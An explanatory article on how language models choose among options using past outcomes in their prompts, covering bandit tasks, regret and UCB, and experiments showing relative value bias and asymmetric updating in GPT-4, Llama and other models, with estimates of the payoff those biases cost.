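# Language models that decide from past outcomes: systematic bias in their choices and what it costs

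## How a language model learns from past outcomes in its prompt

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Given a text, called the prompt, it writes a continuation, which can be an essay, a piece of code, or a decision. Companies and researchers now use such models for repeated decisions, such as which offer to show customers or which experiment to run next. After the first round or two, they can add the results so far to the prompt for the model to use in its next decision. The model's choices are often sensible, but experimenters have also found consistent biases in them, which sometimes make the outcomes noticeably worse and sometimes do no harm.

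### The decision loop

In-context learning means adapting to information in the prompt without any change to the model itself. For example, a small online shop might have a model pick each day's discount. In the morning, an ordinary program writes a prompt that describes the task, lists past offers with the orders each brought in (the outcome record), and asks the model to choose. The model answers with the name of an offer, and the shop shows that offer to its visitors. In the evening, the program counts the orders and adds a line to the outcome record, so the next morning's prompt includes that day's result.

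Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, write the loop as a formula. In round *t* the model works from a context

C_t = (τ₁, r₁), (τ₂, r₂), …, (τ_{t−1}, r_{t−1}),

where each τ is a past attempt and each r is the reward it earned. Only C_t changes from round to round. The model's weights, the very many numbers that training settled, stay as they were.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights after seeing results, and the adjustment remains when the results are gone. What a model learns in context, by contrast, lasts only as long as the text stays in the prompt. Without the shop's record, the model is back where it was on day one, and with another shop's record it may choose differently the same morning. Designers also have to decide what form the record takes. *Can Large Language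 Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested both a raw list of rounds and a summary giving the number of tries and the average result for each option. Prompts have limited space, so a long record has to be shortened. Kwon and colleagues included at most ten past attempts, chosen at random.

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) tested models on arithmetic puzzles, creative writing and simulated science tasks, giving a number as the only feedback on each attempt. Answers improved as the record of attempts and scores in the prompt grew. Performance dropped without the scores, which suggests that the model used the results and not only the list of things tried. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning can happen inside the prompt.

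Kwon and colleagues altered the rewards attached to past attempts. They reversed them, so that failed attempts were marked as good, or replaced them with random values, and the improvement hardly changed. In a stricter test, every condition used the same five past attempts at a programming problem. Of 360 problem-model pairs, 147 did better with a truthful record than with no record, and only 14 of those did better with the true rewards than with either the reversed or the random ones. The order of the attempts had a larger effect. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised the share of answers that reproduced it from 3.0% to 13.2%, whereas changing the reward labels never shifted such a share by more than 1.4 percentage points.

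Their test is sharper because only the rewards varied. But it covers small and mid-range models, mostly writing programs, where each past attempt is a complete answer and imitating it may help whatever its score. When a model picks a discount, the words "free delivery" give it nothing to imitate, so it can learn only from the sales figures. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025) found that models picked the more rewarding option well above chance in simple tasks of this sort. So models can learn from outcomes in the prompt, at least when they have little else to rely on.

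### A choice between two discounts

Suppose the shop has two offers, 10% off and free delivery. Each is an option (the technical literature says "arm"). The two together form the choice set, meaning the group of options on offer together in one decision. What a choice earns is its payoff. To keep things simple, count payoffs in orders and assume every order brings the same profit under either offer. After ten days the outcome record looks like this:

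| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | 10% off | Free del. | 10% off | Free del. | 10% off | 10% off | Free del. | 10% off | 10% off | 10% off |
| Orders | 12 | 9 | 15 | 16 | 11 | 14 | 11 | 13 | 12 | 14 |

The 10% discount ran on seven days and averaged 13 orders a day. Free delivery ran on three days and averaged 12. The discount looks slightly better from these results.

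Suppose free delivery would average 15 orders a day over many days and the discount 13, though the shop can't know this. These long-run averages are the options' expected values. Free delivery is the better offer but has had a few bad days.

A repeated choice of this kind, among options whose payoffs are unknown at first, is called a bandit task, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a gambler choosing among slot machines that look identical but pay differently, then applies the same model to news headlines, prices and medical trials. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) lists recommendation and online advertising among the model's practical uses.

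The standard measure of how well a chooser has done is regret, the payoff lost by not having chosen the best option every time. Slivkins defines it through expected values. Take the gap between the best option and each other option, multiply by the number of times the chooser took that other option, and add up:

regret = Σ (expected value of the best option − expected value of option *a*) × (times *a* was chosen).

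The shop ran the discount seven times, and the gap was 2 orders each time, so its regret is 14 orders. The three disappointing days of free delivery add nothing to the regret, because free delivery was the right choice and the poor results were bad luck.

The shop sees only the orders for the offer it showed. This is partial feedback (Slivkins calls it "bandit feedback"). Under full feedback, the chooser sees the results of all the options. An investor who buys one share each morning has full feedback, because the prices of all the others are available that evening. With partial feedback, each choice affects both what the shop earns today and what its record will contain tomorrow. Trying an option to learn about it is called exploration, and taking the one that looks best now is called exploitation. The shop may lose orders on a day it offers free delivery, but without such days it will never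 discover its mistake.

### Random error, bias and lost payoff

A model's poor choice is often noise rather than bias. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, illustrates the difference with friends at a shooting range. One team's shots land in a tight cluster away from the bull's-eye, so anyone would expect the next shot to land there too. That predictability makes the error a bias. Shots scattered all over the target are also inaccurate, but they don't help anyone predict where the next one will land.

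A language model can scatter in much the same way, because most systems pick its words partly at random and the same prompt can produce different choices. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two kinds of error by putting each question to a model at least thirty times. Their starting point is the textbook identity

error = bias² + variance,

in which bias is the pull towards a particular wrong answer and variance is the inconsistency between one attempt and the next. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, which is a good reason not to read a pattern into a single bad decision.

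Luck in the results is a further source of random error. A model that reads the ten-day record and picks the discount has picked the worse offer, but an excellent statistician might have done the same. To show a bias, an experimenter has to repeat the task with fresh results and with the irrelevant features shuffled. Hayes and colleagues ran thirty independent experiments for each combination of task, model and prompt. They assigned letters to the options at random in each run and varied the listing order from one choice to the next, so that a preference for the letter A or for the first option listed would average out.

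Payoff loss is a separate quantity again. Imagine one chooser that takes the 10% discount every day regardless of results, and another that tosses a coin. The first is as biased as a chooser can be and the second has no lean at all. Their average losses per day depend on what the offers are really worth:

| Expected orders: discount / free delivery | Loss, always the discount | Loss, coin toss |
|---|---|---|
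| 13 / 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 13 / 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 / 13 | 0 | 1 |

In the middle row, the biased chooser loses nothing, even if it wrongly rates the discount as far better, because regret is the payoff gap times the number of choices and the gap is zero. In the bottom row, the biased chooser beats the unbiased one by luck. So knowing that a model leans towards an option isn't enough to tell how much money the bias costs. That also depends on how far apart the payoffs are and how often the model leans towards the worse option.

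### Averages, and how far to rely on them

What would a chooser without a bias do? The simplest procedure is to average each option's results and take the highest average. Under full feedback this works very well as long as the payoffs do not drift. *Bandits with Side Observations* (2018) gives the contrast: with full feedback the total regret of this rule stays under a fixed ceiling however long the task runs, while with partial feedback it can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. (If payoffs do shift over time the rule can fail even with full feedback. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, constructs a sequence in which always following the leader earns nothing at all, though either option, held throughout, would have paid off about half the time.)

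The shop example shows how partial feedback can lead to lost orders. The discount's average is 13 and free delivery's is 12, so on day 11 the rule picks the discount. The discount keeps averaging about 13, while free delivery's average stays at 12 because the shop is no longer testing it. The shop may therefore never show free delivery again, even though it is the better offer, and would lose 180 orders over the next ninety days. Computer scientists call this rule "greedy", and Krishnamurthy and colleagues include it among their comparisons as a method known to fail.

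Averages can also mislead when past results decide whether an option gets another try, because, as Slivkins warns, the option's results then no longer behave like a sample of fixed size. Suppose an option yields 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the chooser tries it a second time only if the first try yields 1. The recorded average will be 0 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. The mean of those averages is 0.375, below the option's true mean of 0.5, because an option that starts badly gets no chance to recover. A chooser that gives up too readily can therefore underestimate options even when it calculates their averages correctly.

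The remedy is to keep track of how uncertain each average is. An average over three days deserves less confidence than one over seven, and the upper-confidence-bound rule, UCB for short, turns this into a method. It gives every option a score made of the average so far plus a margin for what the average might be missing, and then picks the highest score. In its common version, UCB1, with payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

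average + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the number of rounds so far, *n* is the number of times the chooser has tried this option, and ln is the natural logarithm. The margin shrinks as an option gathers results. It creeps up, very slowly, while the option sits unused.

Suppose the shop never takes more than 20 orders a day, so the margin has to be multiplied by 20. After day 10 the discount scores 13 + 16.2 = 29.2 and free delivery scores 12 + 24.8 = 36.8. Both scores are above the 20-order maximum and make no sense as sales forecasts, which is normal with so little data. Only their order matters, and UCB1 picks free delivery because its score is higher. If that brings 15 orders on day 11, free delivery's average rises to 12.75 and its margin falls to 21.9, for a score of about 34.6. The discount's score rises slightly to 29.6, so UCB1 picks free delivery again on day 12.

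Slivkins points out that UCB1 can pick an option either because its results have been good or because it has had few trials, and that either is a reason to pick it. A worse option soon loses its wide margin, so the rule picks it less and less often. Slivkins proves that, for fixed gaps between the options, the regret of UCB1 grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

This is why several studies compare language models with UCB. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) compares models with UCB1 and reports regret as a fraction of the worst possible regret, so 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst. The shop, which lost 14 orders out of a possible 20, would score 0.7. *DORA Explorer* (2026) treats UCB more as an upper reference point than as a fair competitor, because UCB acts on the options directly, while a model has to write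 its choice in words that another program must then decode.

UCB is an imperfect benchmark, however, because it explores a good deal early on to achieve a guarantee that applies over long runs. In *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, Zhou, Li and Wang (2026) studied tasks that end after a set number of rounds. They kept the greedy rule but started each option with some imaginary successes, so that one or two bad results would not rule it out. With the right number of imaginary successes, the rule matched or beat leading exploring algorithms in their simulations. A model that explores less than UCB over thirty rounds has therefore not necessarily chosen badly, and its choices have to be judged by their payoffs.

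An option's average reward and UCB score don't depend on which other options it appeared beside, but a language model's choices can. Relative value bias is a preference for an option because it beat its original rivals, even when another option gives a higher reward. For example, a school would show this bias if it gave a prize to the top pupil in a weak class over the runner-up in a strong class who scored higher on the same exam.

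## Slot machines: choosing the option that used to win

Psychologists found relative value bias in people and animals well before anyone looked for it in a language model. One of the simplest demonstrations is an experiment on people and rats, which *Humans and Rats* (2026), from the Bordeaux neuroscience institute INCIA, summarises for general readers. Both species learned by trial and error to choose within two fixed pairs, A against B and C against D. A paid off more often than B, and C more often than D. The experimenters then offered B against C. B had paid off more often than C, but both people and rats preferred C, which had been the better option in its pair.

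This last step is a transfer test, a test phase that puts known options into new choice sets, usually without showing the results. It is needed to reveal the bias, because someone who remembers only that A beat B and C beat D will choose perfectly as long as the old pairs stay together. In a conflict pair, such as B and C, the option that won in its old choice set pays less than the option that lost in its own. Someone who goes by past wins will take C instead of the higher-paying B.

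### Eight machines in four pairs

Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, gave language models a shortened version of a task that Hayes and Douglas Wedell had used with people. The tests, run in December 2023 and January 2024, used four chat models that are now old: OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the 70-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2.

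The task has eight slot machines, which appear in the same four pairs throughout a learning phase. The mean payoffs are $15 and $18 in the first pair, $21 and $24 in the second, $27 and $30 in the third, and $33 and $36 in the fourth. Individual payoffs are typically within a dollar or so of these means. Each pair appears five times, in random order, for a total of 20 learning choices. After each choice, the experimenters' program adds both machines' results to the outcome record, so the model has full feedback. In the transfer test that follows, the model chooses once from each of the 28 possible pairs. The prompt still contains the complete record, but no new results are added.

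The record lists both machines' results but not which machine the model chose. People in such experiments may pick an old winner out of habit, having picked it many times before. A language model can't form that habit when each choice starts from a fresh prompt that omits its earlier picks.

The model doesn't have to remember anything either, because the prompt lists the past results. In the paper's example prompt, after ten rounds, machine E has paid $18, $19 and $16, and machine A has paid $20 twice. E beat its partner every time and A lost to its partner every time, but both of A's results are higher than E's best. By the transfer test, each machine has five results, so the model only has to work out two averages and compare them. If the machines' true averages are $3 apart, the chance that luck would put the averages of their results in the wrong order is only a few in a million, so misleading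 results can't explain why a model chooses the poorer machine.

Most of the models learned to pick the better machine. By the fifth time a pair came up, GPT-4 Turbo picked it in nearly 99% of cases, the larger Llama in about 82%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 71%, where guessing would give 50%. The smaller Llama reached 58%, which is hard to tell from guessing. Hayes and colleagues continued with only the best two, which makes sense because a model has to learn which machines won before it can prefer past winners.

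Six of the 28 pairings in the transfer test are conflict pairs. The table shows the share of runs in which each model chose the machine that pays more, out of about thirty runs per pairing.

| Old winner against old loser | Gap | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 2 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18 against $21 | $3 | 17% | 50% |
| $24 against $27 | $3 | 13% | 53% |
| $30 against $33 | $3 | 13% | 47% |
| $18 against $27 | $9 | 80% | 63% |
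| $24 against $33 | $9 | 57% | 57% |
| $18 against $33 | $15 | 90% | 87% |

With a gap of $3, GPT-4 Turbo was wrong about five times out of six, much worse than guessing. The same model was almost always right within each learned pair, where the machines were also $3 apart, so the small gap doesn't explain the errors. The difference is that the $18 machine had always appeared beside a worse one, and the $21 machine beside a better one.

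At a gap of $15, GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly in 90% of runs, so it can't have been going by past wins alone, which would have led it to the poorer machine in all six rows. Its choices look more like a compromise between how much a machine paid and whether it beat its partner, with past wins determining the choice when the payoffs were close.

Llama's results are less clear. It was right about half the time in the three closest conflict pairs, down from about 82% at the same gap within the learned pairs, which would fit a weak bias. However, Hayes and colleagues also ran an overall test comparing how often a model chose the $21, $27 and $33 machines with how often it chose the $18, $24 and $30 machines. A model that chooses by payoff should favour the first group, since each of its machines pays $3 more than its counterpart in the second. GPT-4 Turbo clearly favoured the second group, while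 Llama showed no significant preference for either.

### What changed when the wording changed

Hayes and colleagues then repeated the experiment with four variations. Two of them kept the record the same but added a task before the choice. In one, the model rated its feelings about each machine from 1 (extremely negative) to 7 (extremely positive), and in the other, it estimated in dollars how much it would win from each.

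The other two variations changed only the record. In one, each line also gave the difference between the two machines' results, for example that one machine's $19 was $4 more than its partner's $15. In the second, each result had its own line and the rounds were not numbered, so two results from the same round were linked only by being on consecutive lines.

The shares of better-paying choices in the conflict pairs were as follows.

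| Variation | Model | $18 v $21 | $24 v $27 | $30 v $33 | $18 v $27 | $24 v $33 | $18 v $33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate feelings | GPT-4 Turbo | 30% | 20% | 27% | 70% | 69% | 100% |
| | Llama 2 | 60% | 63% | 57% | 87% | 67% | 100% |
| Estimate winnings | GPT-4 Turbo | 97% | 100% | 80% | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| | Llama 2 | 80% | 80% | 93% | 100% | 93% | 97% |
| Differences stated | GPT-4 Turbo | 3% | 3% | 3% | 31% | 14% | 63% |
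| | Llama 2 | 13% | 17% | 10% | 17% | 17% | 20% |
| Separate lines | GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 80% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Llama 2 | 50% | 53% | 43% | 80% | 60% | 87% |

Asking for expected winnings nearly removed the bias in both models. One might put this down to the extra step, since a model that writes something before its answer has more text to work from. But the feelings question also called for a number per machine before the choice, and it changed little. The ratings themselves followed the old pairs, with machines that had beaten their partners getting the warmer scores. It seems to matter that the model estimates the right quantity. (When Hayes and Wedell gave people a similar instruction, it weakened the bias but didn't remove it, so here the models gained more than people did.)

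Stating the differences had the opposite effect. GPT-4 Turbo now took the poorer machine in 97% of the closest conflict pairs. Llama, which had shown no clear bias before, took the $18 machine over the $33 one in 24 of 30 runs. The differences add no information, since anyone can work out that $19 is $4 more than $15. They are useful in the learning phase, where the only question is which of two paired machines pays more, but misleading once the machines are paired differently.

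Putting each result on its own line removed GPT-4 Turbo's bias almost as well as asking for estimates did, without any change to the question. A good part of this model's bias therefore came from showing two results side by side on one line. For Llama, the new layout made hardly any difference. Hayes and colleagues had expected it to weaken the bias, but it clearly did so in only one of the two models, so it would be unwise to assume that it would work for a third.

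### What the bias cost in dollars

Hayes and colleagues don't convert their results into money, but their figures for the conflict pairs allow an estimate. The estimate below assumes that the model answers the other 22 pairings correctly and that each machine pays its mean.

The average loss per choice, which is the regret divided by the number of choices, is then

loss = (1/28) × Σ gap × (1 − share of better-paying choices),

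where the sum runs over the six conflict pairs. For GPT-4 Turbo with the ordinary prompt, the three $3 pairs contribute 3 × (0.83 + 0.87 + 0.87) = 7.71. The two $9 pairs contribute 9 × (0.20 + 0.43) = 5.67, and the $15 pair contributes 15 × 0.10 = 1.50. The total is $14.88 over 28 choices, or about $0.53 a choice.

For scale, someone who always takes the better machine averages $30 a choice. Someone who picks at random averages $25.50, the mean of all eight machines, which is a loss of $4.50 a choice. The loss can also be calculated for someone who knows only which machines used to win. This person takes an old winner over an old loser and tosses a coin between two winners or two losers.

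| Chooser | Average loss per choice | Share of the best possible $30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, estimates winnings | $0.06 | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, separate lines | $0.06 | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, rates feelings | $0.44 | 1.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, ordinary prompt | $0.53 | 1.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, differences stated | $1.01 | 3.4% |
| Knows only who won | $3.64 | 12.1% |
| Picks at random | $4.50 | 15.0% |

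By this estimate, GPT-4 Turbo loses about nine times as much payoff with the ordinary prompt as with either of the two good variations, which change the prompt only slightly. Even with the bias, it still keeps more than 98% of the best possible payoff and loses much less than it would if it didn't learn at all.

The loss is small partly because the model makes most of its mistakes where they cost least. In the conflict pairs alone, it loses $2.48 a choice, whereas a coin toss would lose $3.50. It picks the better machine less often than a coin toss would in the three closest pairs, but it more than makes up for this by avoiding most of the $15 mistakes. This no longer holds when the differences are stated. The loss in the conflict pairs then rises to $4.71 a choice, which is more than a coin toss would lose.

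The 53 cents is also small because past wins and payoffs favor different options in only six of the 28 pairings. In most of the others, a preference for old winners does no harm or even helps. The figure would be much larger in a game made up of pairings like those six, and zero in a game that kept each option with its original partner.

These figures are rough. With about thirty runs per pairing, chance alone could move the 53 cents by about ten cents either way. The assumption about the other 22 pairings is also generous. Random errors in 5% of them would add about 38 cents a choice, though a model that is 99% right on learned pairs probably errs less often than that, and mostly between machines of similar value. The assumption is less believable for Llama, which still got nearly one in five learned pairs wrong by the end of the learning phase. Its conflict pairs cost $0.49 a choice with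 the ordinary prompt and $1.24 with the differences stated, and its true losses must have been higher.

### Five tasks and four models

One game and two models are a narrow basis for a general claim. In March and April 2024, Hayes and colleagues ran a wider test for the 2025 study that the previous section drew on for its method. They gave five slot-machine tasks to four models: later versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, and Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral. They used two prompts. One listed both results from each round, and the other also compared them. For all 1,200 runs, they turned off randomness in the models' choice of words.

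*Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, lists the payoffs of every machine. One task reuses the eight machines that pay $15 to $36, but with 15 learning rounds per pair. Another has machines that produce gains or losses of up to one euro. A third has four machines that pay one point or nothing. The chances of winning the point are 10% and 40% in one pair and 60% and 90% in the other. A fourth has ten machines, arranged in two pairs and two groups of three, that pay $14 to $86.

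In the remaining task, the machine that wins more often can pay less on average. In one pair, one machine pays $26 every time, while the other pays $27 in four rounds out of five and $12 in the fifth. The second machine wins most rounds but averages only $24. People sometimes prefer the frequent winner in such pairs, and the language models did too. For this reason, Hayes and colleagues defined an old winner throughout the study as the machine that gave the better result most of the time.

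Adding comparisons to the plain record raised the share of best-paying choices, averaged over all tasks and models, from .746 to .815 in the learning phase but lowered it from .771 to .734 in the transfer test. However, GPT-4 gained nothing from comparisons during learning, since it ended that phase at or close to a perfect score in most tasks, and Llama did slightly better with them even in the transfer test. Both transfer averages were well above chance, so the models could apply what they had learned to new pairings.

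The fall of under four points in accuracy understates the bias, because a stronger preference for old winners also produces more correct answers wherever the old winner is the better machine, and these partly cancel the extra mistakes in the conflict pairs. To isolate the bias, Hayes and colleagues counted how often the models chose the old winner and compared this with the rate for an ideal chooser, who always takes the higher expected payoff.

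In the $15-to-$36 task, for example, 16 of the 28 pairings are between an old winner and an old loser. The old winner pays more in ten of these, so an ideal chooser would pick it 62.5% of the time. A model that picks it more often must be choosing it in some of the six pairings where it pays less. The table gives the rates for all five tasks, averaged over the four models. An asterisk marks a rate significantly above the ideal.

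| Task | Ideal | Plain record | With comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight machines, $15 to $36 | 62.5% | 72.1%* | 92.6%* |
| Frequent winners against high averages | 50.0% | 57.7%* | 72.1%* |
| Wins and losses up to €1 | 62.5% | 64.3% | 77.6%* |
| Four machines, one point or nothing | 75.0% | 73.8% | 78.7%* |
| Ten machines in pairs and threes | 96.9% | 81.1% | 93.6% |

The 92.6% rate in the first row means the models chose the old winner in nearly 15 of the 16 pairings. At most ten of those choices can have been right, so the models must have chosen the worse machine in at least about 80% of the conflict pairs. By the same reasoning, they chose it in at least a quarter of those pairs when given the plain record. Several of the mistakes were large. When given comparisons, GPT-3.5, Llama and Mixtral all strongly preferred the $18 machine to the $33 one.

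The plain record produced significant bias in only two of the five tasks. The bias could not appear in the bottom row's task, which has no conflict pairs. Whenever an old winner was paired with a machine that had done worse in its own group, the old winner paid at least as much on average, so always choosing it never reduced the expected payout. The ideal rate is below 100% only because two of the pairings have equal averages, which makes either choice fine. The models' rates of 81.1% and 93.6% therefore reflect ordinary mistakes.

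The four-machine task has only one conflict pair, a machine that pays off 40% of the time against one that pays off 60% of the time. Its payoffs are all either one or nothing, and Hayes and colleagues think this also makes it a poor test. With such payoffs, a model that gives more weight to results that confirm its preferences would end up favouring old winners, even if it never compared the two machines' results. The next section takes up this point about learning with a fitted learning rule.

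The rate for the task with wins and losses, 64.3% against an ideal of 62.5%, doesn't rule out a bias. A model that chose at random would take the old winner half the time, which is below the ideal in four of the five tasks. In those tasks, random mistakes lower the rate while the bias raises it, so a model with both can land close to the ideal by chance. The measure therefore sets a high bar for detecting a bias and is likely to miss some.

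This may also help explain why GPT-4 had both the highest transfer accuracy of the four models (.847) and the strongest bias overall. Llama had the lowest accuracy (.641). Hayes and colleagues suggest that the bias may grow with a model's ability, at least up to a point. That is possible, but four models are very few for a trend, and a better learner also makes fewer of the random mistakes that would hide a bias.

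GPT-4 also produced the most lopsided result in either study. To check whether the bias depends on having many machines to keep track of, Hayes and colleagues cut the $15-to-$36 task down to its two lowest pairs. That left four machines, and the results of all four were in the prompt. Offered the $18 machine against the $21 one, GPT-4 chose the better machine in only one of 57 valid runs, so the bias evidently doesn't require many machines.

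Training models to be helpful assistants doesn't seem to cause the bias. A version of Google's Gemma 7B trained only to predict text chose old winners 61% of the time with a plain record and 91% with comparisons, when the ideal was 62.5%. Its internal activity shifted in the same direction as its choices. But Gemma had barely learned the task with the plain record, so the near-ideal 61% doesn't show that it was unbiased. Hayes and colleagues think the bias might come from the models' design or from their training text, since people who judge things by comparison presumably write that way too. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

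### Models that reason before they answer

Both studies prompted the models to choose without explaining why, except where Hayes and colleagues asked for ratings or estimates first. Many newer models work through a problem in writing before they answer. There is some reason to expect less bias from them, because a model that calculates two averages unprompted is doing much the same as GPT-4 Turbo did when it had to estimate its winnings.

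The closest evidence is from *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which gave 20 newer models a choice between two gambles. The study described a gamble either by its odds, such as a 70% chance of $100, or by a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. It compared the models' choices with those of an ideal chooser who always takes the gamble with the higher expected payoff.

Reasoning models from the leading companies, among them GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, stayed close to the ideal even when they had only the lists. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash moved much further from it when lists replaced the odds. The order of the two gambles also influenced the conversational models strongly but hardly affected the reasoning models. Training in mathematical reasoning seemed to account for most of the difference between the two kinds of model, but most of the smaller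 open reasoning models also did clearly worse with lists than with odds.

Ge and colleagues also asked the models for a one-sentence explanation, which brought most of them closer to the ideal. Asking for a mathematical explanation often helped less. The slot-machine prompts banned explanations, so the older models may have looked somewhat worse than they would in ordinary use, where they can write out their reasoning.

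These experiments don't directly test relative value bias, because the model saw two lists of payoffs and chose between those two gambles, and no gamble was later paired with a different one. The results make it likely that a current reasoning model can identify the better of two machines from a record of their payoffs. Ge and colleagues didn't test whether it would still do so after twenty rounds in which the better machine kept paying less than an even better one.

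## The learning rule that reproduces these choices

GPT-4 Turbo's choices looked like a compromise between how much a slot machine paid and whether it had paid more than the machine it was paired with. Hayes and colleagues measured that compromise for the four models in their larger study. They took a short learning rule, of the kind psychologists fit to people's choices, and searched for the settings that made the models' actual choices most probable. The rule turns each result into a value, uses that value to adjust an expectation for the machine, and converts the expectations into the odds of choosing each machine on offer.

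### From a result to a choice

The value of a result is a weighted mix of two scores between 0 and 1:

*v* = (1 − ω) · absolute + ω · relative.

The absolute score places the result within the full range of payoffs so far, so the lowest payoff scores 0 and the highest scores 1. The relative score does the same with only the current round's results. With two machines, the better result therefore scores 1 and the worse one 0, whether they differ by one dollar or fifty. The weight ω (omega) sets how much the relative score counts. At ω = 0 the rule uses only the absolute score, and at ω = 1 it uses only which machine did better in each round.

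In the task with machines averaging $15 to $36, individual payoffs run from roughly $12 to $39, a range of $27. Suppose the $18 machine pays exactly $18 in a round and its partner pays $15. The $18 has an absolute score of (18 − 12)/27 = .222 and a relative score of 1. The average ω that Hayes and colleagues fitted for the plain record was .109, which gives

*v* = .891 × .222 + .109 × 1 = .307.

The $21 machine has a higher absolute score, (21 − 12)/27 = .333, but its relative score is 0 because it loses to the $24 machine it was paired with. Its value is .891 × .333 = .297, slightly below that of the $18 machine. The table adds two more old losers and repeats the calculation with ω = .257, the average for records that also included a comparison of the results.

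| Machine | Absolute score | Relative score | Value, plain record | Value, with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $18 (beat $15) | .222 | 1 | .307 | .422 |
| $21 (lost to $24) | .333 | 0 | .297 | .248 |
| $27 (lost to $30) | .556 | 0 | .495 | .413 |
| $33 (lost to $36) | .778 | 0 | .693 | .578 |

The rule also keeps an expectation *Q* for each machine. It starts at .5 and moves after every result:

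new *Q* = *Q* + α · (*v* − *Q*).

The difference *v* − *Q* is the prediction error, or how much better or worse the result was than expected. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of that error that the rule corrects immediately. With α = .5, the expectation for the $18 machine drops from .5 to .404, then to .355, and settles near .307 after a few more rounds. If α were 1 for the first result, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, *Q* would be the average of the results. A fixed α gives recent results more weight than earlier ones.

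The last step turns expectations into probabilities. When the prompt offers machine 1 first and machine 2 second, the probability of choosing machine 1 is

e^(β*Q*₁ + *b*) / (e^(β*Q*₁ + *b*) + e^(β*Q*₂)).

A large β means that the rule nearly always picks the machine with the higher expectation, and β = 0 means that expectations have no effect. *b* is a bonus for being listed first in the question. In the transfer test, the fitted averages were about 11.1 for β and 1.18 for *b*. With those values, the rule picks the first-listed machine 76% of the time when expectations are equal. In the $15-to-$36 task, the bonus would cancel a payoff difference of about $3.20. Hayes and colleagues shuffled the order, so the bonus didn't favour old winners, but it must have caused some mistakes. The average β was higher in the learning phase, at about 17.9, so choices became more erratic in the transfer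 test. They compare this to forgetting, although the whole record was still in the prompt.

### When the poorer machine overtakes the better one

After enough rounds, each expectation is close to the machine's typical value. The rule then prefers an old winner to a better-paying old loser if

(1 − ω) · absolute score of winner + ω > (1 − ω) · absolute score of loser.

The two absolute scores differ by the payoff gap divided by the range, so the preference reverses when

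gap / range < ω / (1 − ω).

For the plain record, the right-hand side is .109/.891 = .122, so with a range of $27 the rule favors the lower-paying machine at gaps of up to about $3.30. For the record with comparisons, the right-hand side is .257/.743 = .346, which raises the limit to about $9.30.

Hayes and colleagues don't give these limits. Deriving them from the paper's formula requires assuming that the old winner won every round and ignoring noise in both the payoffs and the choices. Noise matters a great deal close to the limit. With the average β and *b*, the rule picks the $18 machine over the $21 one only 52% of the time for the plain record, against 82% with comparisons. The payoffs in a real run also usually span a little less than $27, which would lower both limits somewhat.

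By the same condition, the rule produces a wrong choice at a $3 gap only if ω is above .10, at a $9 gap only if ω is above .25, and at a $15 gap only if ω is above .36. In the first slot-machine study, GPT-4 Turbo usually chose wrongly at $3 but not at $9 or $15, which puts its ω between .10 and .25. When the record stated the differences, it also chose wrongly at $9, so its ω must have been above .25.

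An ω of .257 is too low to explain why three of the four models in the larger study preferred the $18 machine to the $33 one when the record compared results. But .257 is an average over five tasks, and the fitted ω was close to zero in one of them, so ω was probably higher in the $15-to-$36 task.

### Learning more from results that agree with the choice

Hayes and colleagues also let the rule have two learning rates, one for results that support the current choice and one for results that contradict it. A result supports the choice if the chosen machine does better than expected or the unchosen machine does worse than expected. The learning rate is the fraction of a prediction error that the rule corrects. For the plain record, this fraction averaged .488 after supporting results and .155 after contradicting ones. Including comparisons in the record hardly changed either rate.

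This is confirmation bias in updating. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (2017) describes it in people, who learn more from results that favour the choice they have just made. Hayes and colleagues built it into their rule because of an experiment on language models in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024). Claude 1.2, an early model from Anthropic, played in four imaginary casinos with two slot machines each. Each machine had either a 25% or a 75% chance of paying 50 cents and otherwise paid nothing. The model saw only the result of the machine it chose.

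Over 50 runs of 96 visits, the fitted learning rates averaged .86 for results better than expected and .08 for results worse than expected. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, one win would raise the expectation from .5 to .93, and it would then take eight losses in a row to bring it back below .5. Schubert and colleagues found the same imbalance in seven other models, including GPT-4. However, *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) fitted single learning rates to other models and found values of only .09 to .33.

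Among four versions of Llama 2, training on human feedback increased the asymmetry and larger model size reduced it. Hayes and colleagues suspected that relative value bias gets worse as models become more capable, so the two biases may not increase together.

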